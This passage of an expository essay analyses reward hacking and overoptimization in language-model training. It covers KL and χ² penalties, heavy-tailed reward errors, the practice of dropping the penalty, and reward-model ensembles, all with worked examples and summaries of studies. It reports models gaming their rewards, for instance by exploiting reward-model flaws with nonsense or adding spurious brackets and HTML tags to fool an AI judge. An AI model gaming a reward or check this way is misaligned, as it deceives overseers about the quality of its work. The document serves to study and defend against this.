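A KL penalty limits the influence of a reward in a similar way. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference policy gives to response *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as training moves probability onto responses that were rare before. Training with the penalty aims to maximize the expected proxy reward *r* minus β times this divergence:

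$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The designer chooses β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to maximize something under a constraint. The constraint is that the probabilities must sum to 1. With μ as the multiplier, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

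$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

A derivative of zero does not by itself guarantee a maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with this by substituting π* back into the objective, which becomes

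$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers in control theory arrived at it in the 2000s. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that people who train language models "largely rediscovered" it.

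### Three responses under a KL penalty

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt: a plain answer, a better answer, and nonsense that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 6, and their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The formula then gives these results:

| β | Plain answer | Better answer | Nonsense | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
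|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 5.69 | 0.10 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true value rises a little, peaks at about 1.15 when β is near 1.5, and then collapses. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their experiments.

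Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards. The nonsense starts out 900 times rarer than the plain answer but scores 5 points more. At β = 2, training multiplies its odds against the plain answer by about 12, so it remains much rarer. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000. The better answer also gains on the plain answer, but by much less, because it scores only 1 point more.

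The penalty holds back real improvements as well as exploits. If the designer corrected the reward for nonsense to 0, weakening the penalty would only raise the true value, which would approach 2. With the flawed reward, the best β yields a true value of only 1.15. If the errors in the reward are extreme enough, the penalty can fail altogether.

The penalty also preserves the faults of the reference policy. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a reference model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as rewards and β = 1, the trained model still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. If the designer exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, that share falls to 31%, and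 the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

Their general solution gives a maximum reward to every response above a certain threshold and zero to those below it. This cap limits how far the policy can move. But the scheme assumes that the learned reward reflects what the user really wants. In the three-response example, nonsense has the highest learned reward, so it would also get the maximum.

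### How far the analogy holds

The algebra of the two models is closer than it looks. Dividing the training objective by β does not change which policy is best, and it leaves the expected reward times 1/β, minus the divergence from the reference policy. The doctor's problem has the same form. Without a bonus, she puts 0.67 into each task. If *d₁* and *d₂* are the amounts by which she departs from that, then apart from a constant she maximizes

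$$b\,e_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_1 d_2\right)$$

The bonus *b* corresponds to 1/β, and the efforts the agent would make without a bonus correspond to the reference policy. In both cases, a weak incentive mostly leaves existing behavior in place, so the result depends largely on how good that behavior is. A hospital with conscientious doctors can rely on a small bonus, and a developer with a good reference policy can use a large β.

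The doctor and the policy differ in how sharply their behavior responds to stronger incentives. The doctor's efforts change in proportion to the bonus, so doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the hospital's value only from 0.50 to 0.44. The policy's odds change exponentially with 1/β, and halving β from 1 to 0.5 eliminates nearly all the true value. The contrast partly reflects the cost function chosen for the doctor, since some real workers may switch as suddenly as the contractor. But the exponential response follows from the KL penalty in any example.

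A more important difference is that the developer controls the terms. The hospital can only estimate how tired the doctor gets and how much she cares, whereas a developer chooses both β and the reference policy, and can train the same model at several values of β and compare the results. But the model's capabilities limit this control. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer who sets each model's reward and computing budget but cannot change what the model is capable of. Some models may be unable to hallucinate less without getting worse at something else. Such a limit resembles the competition between the doctor's two tasks, and the designer, like the hospital, has to discover it by experiment.

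A model also differs from a worker in having no income to insure against risk, so the oldest argument for weak incentives does not apply to it. Noise in the reward that averages out does not change the model's best policy, because the objective contains only the expected reward, whereas the same noise in a bonus scheme would make a risk-averse doctor's pay less certain. The argument from distorted measurement still applies, because it does not depend on risk aversion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor gets a fixed wage even if he is indifferent to risk, and Baker's worker is also indifferent to it.

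Some researchers go further and treat AI systems as if they worked for pay. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to model an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus its own costs, so contract theory would apply directly. This is plausible for the companies that sell access to models, since they earn revenue and pay for computing, but less so for the models themselves. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks, in 240 runs, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect. Giving the models more resources, which is closer to buying a doctor better equipment than to paying her a bonus, raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

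In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition of an incentive that suits the KL penalty better. A model has an incentive to do something only if training makes the behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Economic models can still be useful under this definition. Agarwal and colleagues borrowed from the economics of crime to train one model to write code and another to check it, adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. They kept adjusting the rewards partly because models change their behavior gradually, whereas people in most economic models jump straight to their best response. For the same reason, a real training run may stop well short of π*, the policy that KL-penalized training is heading toward.

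### The multitask model applied to reward hacking

Wang and Huang built their theorem about unmeasured dimensions on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and they also use it to predict where the distortion will occur. For each dimension of quality *i*, let *wᵢ* be its true weight, *rᵢ* its weight in the evaluation and λ, as before, the weight with which behavior responds to the evaluation. They then define a distortion index:

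$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\,r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

If human raters reward length more than users want it, length has an index above 1, and we would expect the model to pad its answers. Wang and Huang point out that engineers can compute how a reward model's score responds to each feature of an answer, whereas employers can seldom see how a performance measure works as clearly. A developer could therefore list the likely distortions before releasing a model, but would still need the true weights, which have to come from experts or user studies.

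The index is less precise than the paper suggests. A measured dimension with an index above 1 can get too little effort even if all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, whereas the paper states that it always gets too much. Suppose three equally important dimensions have indices of 10, 1.1 and 0.5, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of effort. The second dimension then gets about 1% of the effort instead of a third, because nearly all of it goes to the first.

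Wang and Huang's main new prediction concerns agents, models that use tools such as search engines and code editors. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who evaluates five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, coverage falls toward zero unless evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They argue that a single overall score does not solve this because it compresses all the dimensions into one number. But such a score can still respond to many dimensions, though with the wrong weights, which is closer to Baker's problem than to a missing measure.

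Their assumptions do not establish their conclusion that reward hacking must get worse without limit as agents gain tools. In one example, all dimensions matter equally, λ is one half, every measured dimension has an evaluation weight of 1, and benefits again grow with the square root of effort. The loss then falls from about 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions to 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. If the same total reward is instead concentrated on fewer and fewer dimensions, the loss rises from 11% to 80%.

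The loss can shrink as coverage falls because, in this model, any behavior that the evaluation does not drive serves the true aim. This assumption is generous for a language model, which without the reward behaves like its reference policy, including that policy's faults. The assumption may also fail for a doctor, who might neglect diagnosis even on a fixed wage.

Wang and Huang list cases where their model does not apply, such as formal verification, which can cover every dimension that matters. They also propose a test, not yet run, in which researchers would give the same base model more and more tools and measure its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation. Under their theory, this quality should fall. It might also fall because work with many tools is harder, so the experiment would need a comparison model with the same tools but no training on the evaluation.

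## When the KL penalty fails, in theory and in tests

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives the policy that training approaches, but not how much true value the policy gains or loses along the way. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their gold-reward design, in which a large reward model stands in for human raters. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples *n* responses to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

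Keeping only the best response also shifts the output away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000 and 10 nats for *n* = 60,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward over the reference policy closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

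In both formulas, *a* sets the early gain and *b* the loss that eventually overtakes it, but their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they could keep *a* the same for every size of proxy reward model, so size affected only the loss.

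Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance without raising the gold reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty cannot separate good changes from bad ones, and a developer who can measure gold reward could do as well by stopping training when it peaks.

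The same curve appears in methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic formula. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

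A developer who limits the distance has to decide how much to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their theory, the gain available from *M* human comparisons and a KL budget *K* grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, *K* or log *M*. The budget should therefore grow with log *M*. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000, which raises log *M* only from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the KL budget. The best gold reward followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxy model, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well. They picked or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so the rule still needs to be tested in real training.

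Even a carefully chosen budget can fail, for three reasons that need different remedies. The reward may contain errors so extreme that exploiting them uses almost none of the budget. The divergence may not capture the change that does the damage. Or the penalty may be too weak for a long training run.

### Extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while normally distributed errors are light-tailed. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

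Suppose the error exceeds any *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*². Errors above *t* then average 2*t*. Now consider a policy that produces such errors with probability 10/*t* but otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average error is higher by about (10/*t*) × 2*t* = 20, whatever the threshold, and its divergence from the reference policy is

$$D = \frac{10}{t}\log(10t) + \left(1-\frac{10}{t}\right)\log\frac{1-10/t}{1-1/t^2}$$

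| Threshold *t* | Chance of a larger error, reference policy | Chance of a larger error, new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

As the threshold rises, the increase in average error stays the same while the KL divergence approaches zero. Replacing 10 with 1,000 in this construction would raise the average error by 2,000, and the KL divergence would still approach zero. With a standard normal error, by contrast, raising the average by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least 20²/2 = 200 nats, which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution.

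The policy in the last row differs from the reference policy in about one response in 100,000, so users would hardly notice a change in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, any gain in its average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays the same.

Strengthening the penalty does not help. The formula for the optimal policy divides by *Z*, the average of exp(*r*/β) over the reference policy's responses. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite however large β is, so no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average true value of those responses approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

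The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The policy is trained on responses it generates, so an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a trillion responses would probably never come up. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses is a more realistic danger. Real rewards also have a maximum, because there are only finitely many responses of limited length, but the largest errors may still be big enough for the theorem to be a good guide.

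Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this kind of failure, but it can create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which should be rewarded according to its profit. If its designers bounded the reward, the agent would not learn to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Light-tailed errors and the problem of independence

Results are much better when the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If true value also has no upper limit and the proxy reward varies continuously, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average true value keeps rising, without limit, as the penalty is weakened and β approaches zero.

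Because *V* and *X* are independent and exp((*V* + *X*)/β) is the product of exp(*V*/β) and exp(*X*/β), training favors valuable responses just as strongly as it would if the reward had no errors. If *V* and *X* are both standard normal, training raises the average true value and the average error by 1/β each, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value at every β.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average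 reward by less than 0.03. The reward models' errors are therefore probably light-tailed too, but such a search covers a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If the errors were also independent of true value, Gao and colleagues should not have seen gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors in those reward models were not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. (Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.)

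Errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough to rescue the theorem. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, true value is standard normal, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. It scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly. Very high scores then go almost entirely to ordinary responses with lucky errors, because truly excellent ones are so rare. However strict the selection, the average true value never gets much above 1. (A footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

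Even small errors can cause trouble if they affect responses that the reference policy rarely writes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze an AI judge that overrates such responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the judge scores it two points above a good one. Experts who check 100 ordinary responses have a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones and concluding that the judge is accurate. Training against the judge with β = 0.25 would then raise the share of bad responses from 0.1% to about 75%.

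Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend that experts label the kind of responses the model is likely to write after training, with extra weight on the rarer ones. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels on the original model's responses did not.

### A distance that misses the damage

Gao and colleagues had already warned that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same effect. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a targeted change could alter behavior a great deal and add little divergence.

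This matters most when a model takes many actions in a row. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, so a penalty on the difference between actions stays small even as the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

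Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old frequencies, minus 1, over the new policy's behavior. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalizes behavior that was extremely rare under the old policy less than χ² does.

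Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation ρ with the true reward in the reference policy's behavior. If *G* and *G̃* are the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each in standard deviations, then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Penalizing χ² divergence also blocks the trick in the heavy-tail example, where the divergence is about 100 at every threshold in the table. When the error has a finite variance, limiting χ² divergence limits the average error, but limiting KL divergence does not. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness when it compares states instead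 of actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block a highway's on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulation, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy omitted some of their political cost. The table gives the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

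| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

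The usual penalty on actions prevented disaster in all three simulations, but in two of them it left the policy only about as good as the reference. In the glucose simulation, the new penalty, on both states and actions, achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which is hard to find without the true reward. The new penalty is also harder to compute, because it needs a second network to estimate how much the policy's behavior differs from the reference's.

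For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing situations is the same as comparing actions, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. The true reward was slightly higher with χ² (16.94) than with KL (16.81). It was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The distinction between situations and actions matters more for agents, which use tools over many steps.

### Why developers drop the penalty

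Many developers have stopped using a KL penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, has no KL term. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that moving away from the initial model is acceptable when the goal is to teach reasoning. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty lets the model reach its full potential without destabilizing training. *Olmo 3* (2025) also removes it to allow freer updates and reports no overoptimization.

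Some recipes omit the penalty for practical reasons, as *Aryabhata 2* (2026) does because its two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the policy and the reference policy. Others adjust the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Most of these recipes still limit how much the policy changes in one update, which slows the policy's movement but does not stop it from moving far from the reference policy over many updates.

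Dropping the penalty is safer when the reward comes from an exact check. A check that gives 0 or 1 cannot produce extreme errors, and it usually matches what the designers want. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the same models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One used an exact check of the answer, and the other used a small AI judge that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both also rewarded the right format.

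They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes the policy when small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks in the reward. Odd formatting may fool a judge only in one exact form, whereas a good answer remains good when its wording changes a little. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

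| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one, which fits the developers' experience. The larger model became nearly useless when it was trained with the judge and no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add superfluous brackets and new HTML tags that earned undeserved scores from the judge. This happened even though the judge's scores could not go above 5, so a bounded reward does not prevent ordinary reward hacking.

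Gradient regularization also did better than the KL penalty in training on preferences. An AI judge preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to reference answers 59.2% of the time when the model was trained with gradient regularization, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may steer training toward a broad region where the reward is wrong. A reward that favors long answers might be wrong in this way, since a padded answer stays long when its wording changes.

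Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depends only on distance. Some developers periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. In theory, doing this *i* times should lead to the same optimum as dividing β by *i*. But in the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarize posts, and the gold model rated its summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference policy. No fixed penalty of any strength matched the resets, so the route that training takes evidently matters as well as the distance. However, a different model with 1.5 billion parameters did equally well with or without resets.

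### What the penalty costs, and what happens when it is too weak

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured how much a KL penalty limits gains in the proxy reward when training image generators. The reward depended on whether a picture contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Before training, the model scored 0.63 on this proxy and 9.70 on a measure of human preference not used in training. Without a penalty, the proxy score rose to 0.94, but the preference score fell to 6.91. A uniform KL penalty with β = 0.01 raised the preference score to 10.17 but limited the proxy score to 0.81.

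He et al. then penalized only the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward was furthest above what other reward models' scores would predict, and updated the reference policy during training. The resulting model scored 0.95 on the test, with a preference score of 8.61. Adding a bonus for varied images raised the preference score to 9.27, which is much higher than with no penalty but still lower than with the original model or the uniform penalty. Whether this method is the best choice depends on how much appeal one is willing to lose for accuracy.

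The strength of the penalty matters more as training gets longer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β for checkable rewards, but some developers use much smaller values. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a billion responses. A policy that always uses it has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1,000,000,000), or about 21 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.83, which would cancel most of the benefit if success earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.02, so the exploit is worth using even if it raises the reward by only a few percentage points.

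In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001 on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the proxy reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The table shows the true reward, which they measured on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

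| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The method in the last row first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters change. It then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. Deng and colleagues tried keeping one, five or ten directions, and each time the true reward after two epochs was between 0.51 and 0.53. Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse, although it had succeeded in Ackermann and colleagues' tests.

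Ordinary reinforcement learning at its peak did nearly as well as the new method, so stopping there would have avoided most of the damage. But a developer would need a loophole-free test to recognize the peak. The new method instead requires a set of examples that the developer knows to be clean. All the runs used the same weak KL penalty, so they don't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the collapse, or how much less mathematics the model would have learned under it.

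## Experiments with several reward models, compared with several indicators

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move to exploit the errors in a reward model, but leaves the errors in place. Developers use a reward-model ensemble to reduce the errors themselves. They train several reward models and combine the scores, hoping that when one model scores a response too high, the others will not. Campbell recommended multiple indicators for the same reason. He and the psychologist Donald Fiske had set out the reasoning 17 years before his paper on social programs.

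### Why agreement within one method proves little

Every test score depends partly on the trait the tester wants to measure and partly on the method. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, also picks up people's habit of describing themselves favorably. A second questionnaire would pick up the same habit, so the two could agree closely even if neither measured honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore distinguished reliability from validity. A measure is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, if methods as similar as possible agree. Only agreement between methods as different as possible is good evidence that it is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing.

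In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of honesty were fairly reliable (0.80), but they correlated at 0.78 with the ratings of school drive, so the children had hardly distinguished the two traits. The ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test, slightly less than with courtesy or school drive on that test. The children had probably formed a general impression of each classmate and used it for every question.

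Campbell and Fiske recommended "multiple operationalism", which means measuring one concept by two or more methods with different weaknesses. They compared it to looking at a distorted room. Countless room shapes would look the same from one fixed viewpoint, and a second viewpoint rules out most of them. The methods should differ in situation, scoring procedure, and the observer's role. Two clearly distinct methods are enough to demonstrate agreement. The tester should also measure at least one other trait, because a measure of honesty fails if it agrees as well with measures of school drive as it does with other measures of honesty.

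At the hospital with the four-hour target, two clerks who time waits with the same clock will agree on every wait, even when the clock starts late. Only a different kind of record, such as the ambulance log, can reveal the error.

### What averaging can remove

Averaging several judges has a similar limit, which a short formula makes exact. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply it to AI judges, and survey statisticians have long used an equivalent one. Suppose that *J* judges score the same responses, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors then contains *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by *J*² gives the variance of the average error:

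$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the number of judges grows, but the second approaches ρσ². The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

| Average correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 50 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
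| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance, and averaging fifty leaves 51%. Averaging two judges with unrelated errors leaves 50%, slightly less than with the fifty. This is the arithmetical case for multiple operationalism, but it assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If the second of two judges with unrelated errors has three times the error variance of the first, the plain average is no better than the first judge alone. Giving the noisier judge a quarter of the weight would still reduce the error variance to 75% of the first judge's, so even a fairly poor second method can help if its errors are different.

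### Reward models that differ only by seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles with Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design. They used open models, including a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In their main experiments, each ensemble contained five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

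The team compared three ways of combining the scores. Mean optimization averages them. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it penalizes responses on which the models disagree. Here are some made-up scores, with a multiple of one half:

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
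|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nonsense that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nonsense that fools all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first kind of nonsense above the good answer, while the two conservative rules rank it below. No rule helps with the second kind, which exploits an error shared by all the reward models.

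Human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues ran each experiment both with accurate labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. For best-of-*n* sampling, they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with accurate labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization with either set of labels, but taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

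The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably limited the gold reward. The two remedies therefore work well together, presumably because the ensemble removes many of the exploits that a strong penalty would otherwise have to block.

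Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty penalty. This supports their explanation that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce responses that one or two of the models score too highly. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, so a sixth would probably have added little.

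However, the design favored ensembles. The reversed labels were scattered errors, which are unlikely to give all five models the same bias. A human preference for long answers would bias every label toward length. The gold reward model may also have scored long answers higher, in which case the experiment would have counted length as quality.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their reward models on human judgements and also varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it for a particular job, such as scoring responses. The members of most ensembles share the same pretraining because it is expensive. The team pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five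 models of each size differed only in their seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task.

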